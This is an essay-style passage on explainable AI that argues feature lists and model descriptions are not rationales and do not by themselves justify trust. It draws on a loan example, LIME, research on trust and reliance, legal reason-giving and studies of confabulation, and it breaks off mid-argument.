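# Why explaining an AI decision is not the same as giving people reason to trust it, and what needs explaining in high-risk domains

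## The argument and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways of making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. For example, a model might compute a probability of disease from a patient's test results, or a score from a loan application. Each input to a model is called a feature. Many models combine their features in such complex ways that nobody can follow how the inputs produce the output, and researchers call these models black boxes.

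Hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies use such models in decisions that people once made alone, and a person on the receiving end of a decision commonly wants to know why it went as it did. Researchers and governments have promoted explanation as the remedy, often with the further promise that it will lead people to trust the system. Critics doubt the further promise. When one person accepts another's decision, the ground is often a rationale, meaning the considerations offered in favour of the decision, stated so that others can assess and dispute them. An account of how a computer arrived at an output is a different thing. Set out in steps, the critics' argument runs:

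1. People often trust another person's decision because that person gives a rationale for it.
2. Explanations of AI decisions mostly report which features mattered, what type of algorithm produced the output, or how complex the model is.
3. None of these is a rationale.
4. So an AI decision that comes with an explanation has not thereby earned the trust that a reasoned human decision can earn.

Even if the conclusion is true, an AI decision might still deserve trust on other grounds, such as the system's long record of being right. The conclusion also does not cover every explanation, since premise 2 is only about most explanations. Reaching the conclusion also requires an unlisted assumption that facts about features, algorithms and complexity do not justify trust in some other way. Someone who thinks a list of features can show that a system is sound could accept all three premises and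 still reject the conclusion.

### Mara's loan application

In an invented example, Mara asks a bank for a loan of 12,000. The bank's model uses two features, her income (30,000) and the share of her available credit that she already uses (85%, according to the bank's records). The model gives her an approval score of 0.30, below the threshold of 0.50, so the bank turns her down. But the recorded share is wrong, because Mara has paid off a card and the true figure is 60%.

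Mara asks for an explanation. The bank could send her a list of features showing that the score depended on her use of credit and her income, perhaps with a number for each one's contribution. This is true and may be useful, but she can spot the error and ask for a correction only if the list includes the recorded value of 85%. With or without that value, she does not learn why heavy use of credit should count against a borrower, or why it should count so heavily that someone with her income gets no loan.

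The bank could instead tell Mara that her score came from "a gradient-boosted model with 400 trees". Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a number. Gradient boosting adds up these numbers, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. This answer would be equally true of every applicant the bank approved with the same model, so it cannot explain why the bank approved them and refused Mara, let alone support the refusal.

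Or a loan officer could state the bank's policy and defend it. The officer tells Mara that the bank does not lend to people with her income who are close to their credit limits, because they have little to fall back on when an unexpected bill arrives, and a loan they cannot repay harms them as well as the bank. The bank's record has her at 85% of her limit. Mara can dispute that figure, which is really 60%. She can say that the policy does not fit her because she has savings, or she can attack the policy itself by asking whether borrowers near their limits really do miss more payments. The officer's rationale is bad because it rests on a false record, but Mara now knows enough to show that.

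However, the score of 0.30 came from the 400 trees, and the officer has given no evidence that the trees follow the policy. If they do not, the bank has given a respectable reason for a decision that was made on some other basis. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and a rationale can lack it as easily as a list of features can.

### The vocabulary of explainable AI

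An explanation of Mara's score alone is a local explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) describes a global explanation as one that shows how a model uses its features on average across all its predictions. Here, a global explanation would show how the bank's model treats credit use and income among applicants generally. The most common type of local explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output, calculated by a chosen method.

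Writers in the field disagree about what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean, and some treat them as synonyms. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish them in a way that many critics share. An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how its inputs lead to its output, so the model itself serves as the explanation. Explainability usually comes from a post hoc explanation, which a second procedure computes after training, often by approximating the model with a simpler one. Afroogh and colleagues point out that such an approximation cannot match the original black-box model in every respect, because an understandable copy that did would make the original unnecessary.

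NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an extract from a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, distinguishes the terms differently. There, transparency answers the question "what happened", explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". NIST's "why" covers why a system made a particular prediction and what the output means to the user. Neither has to include a reason to think the prediction is right, although interpretability sounds the closest of the three to a rationale.

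Opacity also depends on who is looking. Afroogh and colleagues say a model can be a black box to developers, subject experts or lay users, and it may be opaque to one group but not another. Because the bank's model uses only two features, a specialist with access to it could chart every possible score on one sheet of paper. Mara has no access, and might not understand much of the chart even if she had it.

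She is one of several stakeholders. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses or checks an AI system, or is affected by its outputs. The developer may want to find faults in the model, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank's refusals as a whole comply with the law. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* argues that existing explanations may satisfy a developer's curiosity but fail the people who are owed a justification for a decision.

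That failure matters most in a high-risk domain, a field such as medicine, credit, hiring or justice where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness, which the bank's model does. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

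### How explanation became the route to trust

People wanted computers to explain their conclusions before XAI existed. Early AI systems reasoned with explicit logical rules and could print a trace of their inference steps. But Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that these systems did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation. Models that learn from data are harder to explain, because most of them have no readable trace to print.

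In 2016 trust moved to the centre. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method named LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which works on any model without looking inside it. To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and records what the model returns for each. It then fits a simple model to the results and gives more weight to the copies that stay closest to the original. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

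ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how far g differs from f in the neighbourhood of x, which πₓ defines, and Ω(g) is the complexity of g. The formula balances g's faithfulness to f near x against its simplicity, and no term depends on whether f's output is correct.

The paper's opening example is a model that predicts flu. LIME produces a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues expect a doctor to compare the list with prior knowledge when deciding whether to trust the prediction. The list does not supply that knowledge, so the doctor must already know how flu presents to recognise sneezing as a reason to suspect it.

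Their more persuasive example is a classifier that should not be trusted. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" happened to be labelled "Atheism". So a list of features can expose an unsound model that has an excellent test score. The example does not show whether a list of plausible features can establish that a model is sound.

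In August of the same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, presented a planned XAI programme to prospective bidders. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), show a user facing an opaque system and asking, "When can I trust you?" The programme was for end users who need to understand a system's rationale to trust it appropriately. DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. It launched the programme in May 2017 with 11 development teams and another team to study the psychology of explanation.

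Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can "explain their rationale to a human user", along with their strengths, weaknesses and likely future behaviour. Their example is an image classifier that labels a picture as a cat and adds that it has fur, whiskers and claws. These features pass for a rationale because every viewer already knows what a cat looks like, whereas the figure of 85% has no such obvious connection with refusing a loan. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) still uses the word, describing explainability as what would let people understand the "rationale" behind a system's outcomes.

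### Where the argument is open to dispute

Premise 1 is partly about what people do and partly about whether they are right to do it. Some people clearly want reasons before they trust. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) identifies several lines of thought behind people's judgements of AI systems, including that nobody should trust what they cannot question and explain. Another, that a system cannot perform as well as a human, has little to do with reasons. People also often trust without a rationale. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes trust as something people fall back on when explanation runs out, but an inferior substitute because it does not let them connect new knowledge with what they already understand. Human decisions can be opaque too, since people often cannot tell what motivated someone else. How far the argument can rely on premise 1 is therefore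 a question for the philosophy of trust and of reasons as well as for psychology.

The evidence for premise 2 comes from surveys of existing methods. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations that identify the attributes behind a decision from explanations that also show how the model used them. They add that the literature at the time largely neglected a further kind, which would trace a decision back to the training data and background knowledge. Afroogh and colleagues cite a later review by Hoffman of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave users only shallow support for making sense of the AI. Large language models are the obvious exception to the premise, because they can write sentences in the form of a rationale. For these models, the dispute shifts to whether those sentences are faithful to how the model reached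 its decision.

Premise 3 depends more on analysis than on data, but one finding is relevant. A study reported in Communications of the ACM found that leading explanation methods regularly disagreed about the basis of an algorithm's conclusions. Most practitioners had no way to resolve these disagreements and might just pick the explanation that suited what they already believed. If two methods gave Mara's bank different lists for the same score, the bank could hardly present both as the consideration that decided her case.

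Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) summarised DARPA's own user studies, which had 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only where the task was hard enough for them to help. Letting users advise the system raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Atf and Lewis also note research in which explanations did not always strengthen trust. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) offers one reason why. Even a user with a clear post hoc explanation of a highly accurate model must still decide whether to act on its output, and that decision depends on the user's goals, resources and aversion to risk.

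All these findings are about whether people trust a decision, while the argument is about whether they have good reason to. If applicants in Mara's position trusted the bank more after reading a list of features, that would show that the list was persuasive, but not that the bank had the right figure for her credit.

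## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Mara, the loan applicant, could have good or bad reasons for trusting her bank, or she could go along with its decision without trusting the bank. Researchers who study trust in AI distinguish these cases using definitions taken mostly from earlier work on trust between people.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trusting someone's decision therefore means being willing to be vulnerable to it in the expectation that it will be sound. Trust requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the boss's reaction, and for that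 reason they will not risk bringing any.

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities people see in others. Ability is skill in a particular area, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. Someone can have one of these without the others. A manager of great ability and integrity who has no attachment to a junior employee might use the employee's admission of a mistake to help the company at the employee's expense. Figures on how well the bank predicts repayment would give Mara evidence of its ability, but they would not show whether the bank cares what a refusal does to her, or whether she could accept the principles behind its lending.

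Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system. To adapt the idea to machines, they replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does and has done), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They argue that people tend to trust a system if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem able to achieve their goals. Defenders of AI explanations can draw on this argument, because a list of features is information about process. But the list helps only users who can judge whether the process suits the case.

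Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People rely on an output when they act on it, whatever their attitude to its source. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. In a study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), 300 people received AI advice on which students were likely to drop out, and the trust they reported correlated only weakly with their reliance.

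The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from mere reliance by whether people have confidence in others' good will. After someone has poisoned food on a local shop's shelves, customers may have to keep buying there, so they still rely on the shop but no longer trust it. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Many later philosophers have dropped "or at least let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects this reading. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, while one who sends the promised paper to a rival journal betrays the editor.

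### Following the right answers

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to reject one that would help. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and refused to use automated controllers.

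However, a user's overall level of trust can match a system's capability even if the user follows it in the wrong cases. Suppose two doctors, Ruth and Owen, use the same AI for the same 100 diagnoses. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Because each diagnosis is yes or no, a doctor who overrides a wrong answer gets the case right.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 64 |
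| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 5 | 16 |
| Answers followed in all | 77 | 80 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 15 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 87 | 68 |

Ruth and Owen follow the AI about equally often, but Ruth makes 19 more correct decisions. She comes much closer to appropriate reliance, which means following an output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Spillner and colleagues call accepting incorrect advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Ruth makes 5 errors of overreliance and 8 of underreliance, while Owen makes 16 of each.

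Owen follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so he cannot tell them apart. He could expect the same 68 correct decisions by choosing at random which 80% of the answers to follow, and he would have got 80 by following every one. Yet he follows the AI exactly as often as it is right, so anyone who measured his trust by that rate would call it perfectly calibrated. He lacks something close to what Lee and See call specificity, trust that varies with what the system can do in a particular function or at a particular moment.

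An explanation that made Ruth follow the AI more often could therefore do harm. If it led her to accept three more wrong answers, she would follow 80 answers, as many as Owen does, and her correct decisions would drop from 87 to 84.

### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular. They call this a contract, even if no one has spelled it out, and it might cover accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. In their credit-scoring example, the loan officer risks a borrower defaulting, while the applicant risks being denied a loan she deserves. Evidence that the model protects the bank from defaults might therefore satisfy the officer but give an applicant like Mara no reason to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues add that an applicant can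 trust the model only if she can choose whether to use it. If every lender open to Mara used the same model, she would be exposed to it without having trusted it.

A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. More broadly, trustworthiness covers all the properties of a system and its operators that make trust in the system deserved. Trust is warranted if this trustworthiness caused it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds an accurate model with an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface is right about the model, but would trust it just as much if it were inaccurate. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even though it may never lead to a bad result. Researchers could test how much trust is warranted by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse, and measuring again. A larger fall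 in trust would indicate that more of it was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. For an AI, an explanation is the equivalent of citing studies, and good results on test cases that resemble the cases to come are the equivalent of the record. But an explanation warrants trust only if the user grasps how the model really reasons and that reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning. A layperson could follow every step of a short decision tree for a specialist medical question and still have no view on whether the steps were right.

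An explanation can also win trust without revealing the model's reasoning. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* warns that large language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people persuaded by them may ask for fewer explanations later. Such trust is unwarranted even when the answer is correct, because it comes from the persuasiveness of the explanation rather than the quality of the model.

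### When an explanation would foster trust

Ferrario and Loi propose that explainability "fosters trust in AI" if and only if it supports a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy and, because of this belief, leads the user to monitor the AI less than they would have without an explanation. Trustworthy here means reliable, and monitoring includes anything a user does to check an output, such as discussing it with colleagues. An explanation can fail to meet either condition.

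An explanation can support a justified belief only if it is evidence that the AI is reliable. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations are such evidence, since a hospital can establish reliability by testing the system on known cases, whether or not anyone can explain it. They think it would be a mistake to trust an explainable model that developers have tested on a few datasets more than an unexplained one that has succeeded on many varied ones. The newsgroup classifier is a difficulty for their view, because it did well on its test and only LIME's list of words exposed the fault. They could answer that a more varied test would have exposed it too. They accept that explanations help developers find faults, but argue that after the repair only the improved model's test results justify trust. This shows that explanations are dispensable in principle, though a hospital without varied test data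 may have nothing better.

The words "because of this belief" add a causal requirement. Suppose a doctor learns from a journal that the system performs well, and trusts it for that reason. If she also looks at its explanations but would have trusted it just as much without them, the explanations have not fostered her trust. Explanatory information can also change behaviour without justifying the change. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who stops checking outputs because a new function displays summary statistics about the training data. A doctor who is not free to check the outputs also monitors them very little, but not because she trusts the system.

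The requirement of less monitoring is the hardest to meet, because reading an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is itself monitoring. In one of Ferrario and Loi's cases, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience to hers, so she hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output are far from the lesion, so she goes with her own judgement. The explanation is useful, but it involves extra checking and leads her to reject the output.

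The conclusion that explainability does not add to a user's trust depends on equating trust with low monitoring. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party, so a person can trust and still monitor. By that definition, a doctor who reads every explanation and becomes more willing to act on the AI's outputs has come to trust it more.

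Ferrario and Loi defend the slogan by arguing that a patient trusts the doctor and the AI together, rather than either alone. Explanations may make this pair more reliable by helping the doctor catch the AI's errors. In the example of the 100 diagnoses, Ruth and the AI reach 87 correct decisions, the AI alone 80, and Owen and the AI 68. Patients have reason to choose Ruth because she does not trust the AI completely. But they will seldom see such figures, because data on individual doctors are scarce and sensitive. Ferrario and Loi therefore suggest using explainability as a substitute. It is a weak one, because Owen could have the same explanations on his screen as Ruth. Whether explanations make users more like Ruth is a question for experiments.

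### Explanations that rightly lower trust

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that manages the queue for donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors properly, except that it reduces a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule completely, and understanding it gives them a reason not to trust the algorithm.

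A patient who had seen only the legitimate factors might have trusted the algorithm, so a fuller and better explanation would rightly lower trust. Jacovi and colleagues would call this distrust warranted because a real flaw in the system causes it, and they consider such distrust a proper aim of explanation. A hospital that judged explanations by how much they raised trust would count this one as a failure.

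The example is immediately convincing because everybody knows that a person's car is irrelevant to who should get an organ. If the rule had penalised patients who live far from the hospital, understanding it would not be enough to judge it. Distance might affect how well a transplant goes, and judging the rule would require evidence of whether it does, which a statement of the rule does not include.

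Two sensible people may respond differently to an explanation that shows a model is sound, because their goals, resources and attitudes to risk may differ. For this reason, Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sees "no simple correlation between explanation and trust". Suppose two doctors receive the same output and the same clear explanation. One can order a second scan within the hour, while the other works in a remote clinic and must either operate or wait. The first may reasonably hold off while the second acts on the output, though both understand the AI equally well. Páez treats acting on an output as part of trust, whereas Lee and See would call it reliance. Under either definition, the quality of an explanation is not enough to determine how much someone should trust the AI.

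### Trust in the machine or in the people behind it

Baier was not writing about computers, but her account of trust as reliance on good will implies that nobody can properly trust a system that has none. People could still rely on a diagnostic model if it were regular enough to plan around, as Kant's walks were. Mayer and colleagues also restrict their definition of trust to parties whom people perceive as acting with volition. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* instead requires one party to make itself reliant on another within a joint enterprise, where each does what it is supposed to do. That still seems to require a partner who can commit to a share of the work, and the bank's 400-tree model has made no such commitment.

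On the other side, Lee and See point out that people respond to technology socially. They also note that workplace and laboratory studies have measured trust in machines consistently and found that it influences whether people use them. Ferrario and Loi leave good will out of their definition of trust, so it fits machines as easily as people. Jacovi and colleagues take a middle position, holding that people trust an AI when they attribute intentions to it and otherwise merely rely on it.

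The evidence from psychology establishes that people have an attitude towards machines that resembles their trust in one another, but not that this attitude is fitting. A user may be wrongly convinced that a chatbot means well, and on Jacovi and colleagues' definition this mistake would be enough to turn reliance into trust. The choice between the words "trust" and "reliance" matters little for judging whether a model's outputs are accurate, since a person can also ask whether reliance is appropriate. It matters more when something goes wrong, because only someone capable of honouring Mara's trust can have let her down.

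The people and institutions behind a system can do that. Babic and colleagues compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors and patients have trusted for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. That trust rests on clinical trials, regulators and the patient's physician. If people believed that the US drug regulator had no interest in protecting patients, its approval would not make them trust a drug. Lee and See's third ground for trusting automation, purpose, also refers to what the designers intended. In Mara's case, people at the bank chose the two features, set the threshold and kept the faulty record.

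Babic and colleagues concede that institutions may abuse the trust placed in them and that their credibility may be exaggerated. The system's performance also still matters, since a regulator's approval is weak evidence unless the trials behind it were sound. But moving the trust to institutions does change what evidence Mara should look for. Baier observes that customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust him not to want them harmed. Similarly, Mara can rely on the bank's wish to avoid bad loans. Whether she should also trust the bank depends on such things as how it treats applicants who find mistakes in their records, which no list of features from the model could show her.

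## Why a rationale supports trust in a human decision, and whether it should

Mara's loan officer told her the bank's policy and the figure that made it apply to her. Whether this should make her trust the decision depends partly on what sort of reason the officer gave. Philosophers distinguish the considerations that motivate people from those that justify their actions, and both from the causes of their behaviour.

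Babic and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a man called John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time, because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him if he has the disease. He could get a test from his doctor, but he cannot be bothered to go.

John's motivating reason, the consideration he acted on, was that giving blood would get him tested. A normative reason is what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not it moved anyone. On balance, the normative reasons favoured going to the doctor, who could have told John the same thing without exposing a patient to infected blood. A causal explanation of the donation covers whatever produced it, including things John never took to count in its favour. For example, if John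 would not have donated had the van stopped across town, the van's location helped cause the donation but was not his reason for it.

The same consideration can be both a motivating and a normative reason. Jonathan Dancy, another philosopher whom Babic and colleagues quote, says that the two words only indicate whether we are asking what moved someone to act or what was a good reason to act. If a healthy donor gives blood because hospitals are short of it, the shortage is both what moved the donor and a good reason to give.

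The rationale a person gives for a decision may not be their real reason, and it may not justify the decision. Suppose John tells the nurse that he has come to help patients. That is a good reason to give blood, but it was not his reason, and it does not outweigh the risk he is hiding from her. Mara's officer, by contrast, could give the real reason for the refusal, but that reason could be a bad policy.

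### What stating a rationale does

A stated rationale gives other people something to check, as the officer's figure and policy did for Mara. Babic and colleagues describe a judge deciding whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act covers wetlands. Readers can test the judge's interpretation by asking whether wetlands generally connect to rivers, or what the drafters intended, without knowing whether the judge wants to protect wetlands. But people can only check a rationale if they have access to the relevant facts. Mara knows that she paid off a card, but she would need the bank's data to find out whether borrowers near their limits miss more payments.

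Stating a reason also commits the speaker beyond the case at hand. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) argues that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe it to similar patients, although other considerations may outweigh it. If you say you support Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend can ask you to give to another charity that does the same. You may refuse, but you will have to point to a difference between the charities or say you have run out of money.

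If the officer approves someone next week who has Mara's income and uses 88% of their credit, Mara can ask what distinguishes the two cases. If the officer has no good answer, she has evidence that the policy was not the bank's real reason for refusing her. People can test whether a reason is sincere this way without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking, but only if they can see enough of the other decisions.

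Courts do not always honour such commitments. In Shelley v. Kraemer (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled against property agreements that excluded buyers by race, reasoning that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. Schauer observes that the Court was later unwilling to follow this reasoning, for example when property owners used trespass law to remove civil rights demonstrators. Lawyers call a decision unprincipled when a court will not apply its stated reason again. But a court that gives a broad reason and keeps to it has less freedom in future cases, whose details it cannot foresee.

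People who give a rationale also become answerable for it. Mara can show the officer proof that the figure is wrong, and she can complain to a manager if the officer will not listen. Because the officer has already claimed that there was a good reason for the decision, the officer cannot reply that it simply came out that way.

Finally, giving reasons shows respect. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, imagine an official who turns down a request for benefits and refuses to explain why. Instead, she describes who appointed her, when and under what laws, and shows that she takes care to avoid bias. All of this may be true and informative, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi doubt that she has treated the applicant as a rational being, because she has justified the arrangements around the decision without explaining the decision itself.

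Sarid and Ben-Zvi consider an objection that the official's information is itself an indirect reason. If her procedures are sound, people have grounds to accept her decisions without knowing what supports each one. They agree that agencies may sometimes give only indirect reasons, for instance when the facts do not settle what to do and somebody must choose quickly. The case is different when an agency relies on a prediction about a particular person, because the agency assumes that something about this person supports the decision but cannot say what. They insist that this is a drawback, though they accept that greater accuracy may outweigh it.

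According to Mayer and colleagues, one reason to trust people is their integrity, meaning that they keep to principles we accept. Mara cannot judge whether she accepts the bank's principle until somebody tells her what it is, and she cannot judge whether the bank keeps to it without comparing cases. A rationale gives her reason to trust the bank mainly by making these judgements possible. If nobody ever checks the bank's reasons, the bank risks nothing by stating them, so they are weak evidence that it deserves trust.

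People also accept many important decisions without hearing a rationale. Juries do not explain their verdicts. According to Schauer, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions for review in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument. It typically gave no reasons for rejecting the other petitions. So even in law, where reasons are especially valued, they are only one possible basis for trust in a decision.

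### Four functions of reasons in law

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four functions of reason-giving in law and ask which of them an AI explanation could serve for the people it affects.

One function of giving reasons is to make decisions better and more just. Officials who expect to justify a decision tend to take more care over it, and may avoid decisions they could not defend. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explaining an AI output has little such effect, because a model has no reputation to worry about and makes the same prediction whether or not anyone explains it afterwards. They concede that the people who design and deploy the model might feel some of the pressure, but think the effect is probably smaller. It could still matter, since a manager at Mara's bank who knew that every refused applicant would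 see the recorded figures might have had the records checked.

Reasons also support due process, which includes the right to a hearing and the right to challenge a decision. They help people prepare a challenge and estimate its chances, and they leave a record for a reviewing court. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that AI explanations serve these purposes poorly. In their view, methods such as LIME produce only a clue that experts must investigate further, and most laypeople cannot interpret the resulting charts. Lenders also have an incentive to give ambiguous explanations, because their interests conflict with those of applicants. However, even a poor explanation can be enough for a successful challenge. If Mara's list of features showed the wrong figure, that would be enough for her.

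The third function is to acknowledge the human agency of both the person who decides and the person affected. When a model makes the decision, there is no human decider whose agency the reasons could express. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues leave open whether a machine's explanation can acknowledge the agency of the person who receives it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's example of an official suggests that having a human speaker is not enough, since the official is human and her answer still shows little respect.

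Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the function AI explanations serve well is strengthening the decision-maker's authority. People more readily accept a decision as legitimate when they are given reasons, and a fluent machine-made explanation may achieve this better than an official could. The researchers see this as a danger because it can raise acceptance without making the decision better or easier to contest. They cite a 2017 review in which Nunes and Jannach examined hundreds of papers and found that research on explanations as a means of transparency had levelled off or declined, while research on using them to increase trust and to persuade had grown sharply.

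*Lost in Translation* (2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, traces the mismatch to the legal practice's assumption that one human is explaining a decision to another. On this view, much of the value of reasons comes from the social pressure they put on the person who has to give them. That explains why Mara should care who is answerable for her refusal, but not why she should believe what that person tells her.

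### Reasons invented afterwards

A rationale can report what moved someone only if they know what moved them. Psychologists have found striking cases in which people do not.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 people in a shop to judge the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings and choose the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

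In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted people who later said they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Psychologists call the failure to notice the swap choice blindness, and they call the sincere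 invention of an explanation confabulation.

Listeners can be as uncritical as speakers. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

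| Share who agreed | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. This suggests that people pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake. The evidence is weak, since each large-favour group had about 25 people, and the gap between the 42% who agreed when given the real reason and the 24% who agreed when given the empty one came to four people. Waiting for a photocopier is also much less serious than losing a loan.

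The other experiments have a similar limitation. Nobody could have had a good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings, and few people have a policy for judging faces, so one would expect the participants to make up reasons. A loan officer applying a written rule, however, has a real reason available before deciding, and colleagues can check whether the rule covers the case.

Professional training does not remove the problem. According to Schauer, the Legal Realists, a school of American legal thought, held that judges often sense the right outcome first and then search for rules and precedents to support it. Even judges outside the school sometimes say that a judgment "will not write", which implies that they reached it before finding the legal support. The phrase also suggests that writing can expose a bad decision. If a judge gives up a first impression because no honest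 argument will support it, having to write reasons has affected the outcome, even though the judge reached a view first.

### The charge of a double standard

If people cannot reliably report why they decided, it may be unfair to demand such a report from a machine. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. They accept that transparency and explainability matter, but object to asking more of AI than anyone could get from a person.

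Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls the reasoning behind such complaints the equal opacity argument. It holds that people cannot give a full and accurate account of what caused their decisions, yet others generally accept the reasons they supply afterwards, so similar after-the-fact explanations should be enough for AI. Peters quotes a later proposal by Zerilli that would make the comparison precise by requiring explanations of an AI system to let people predict its outputs at least as accurately as explanations of human deciders let them predict human decisions.

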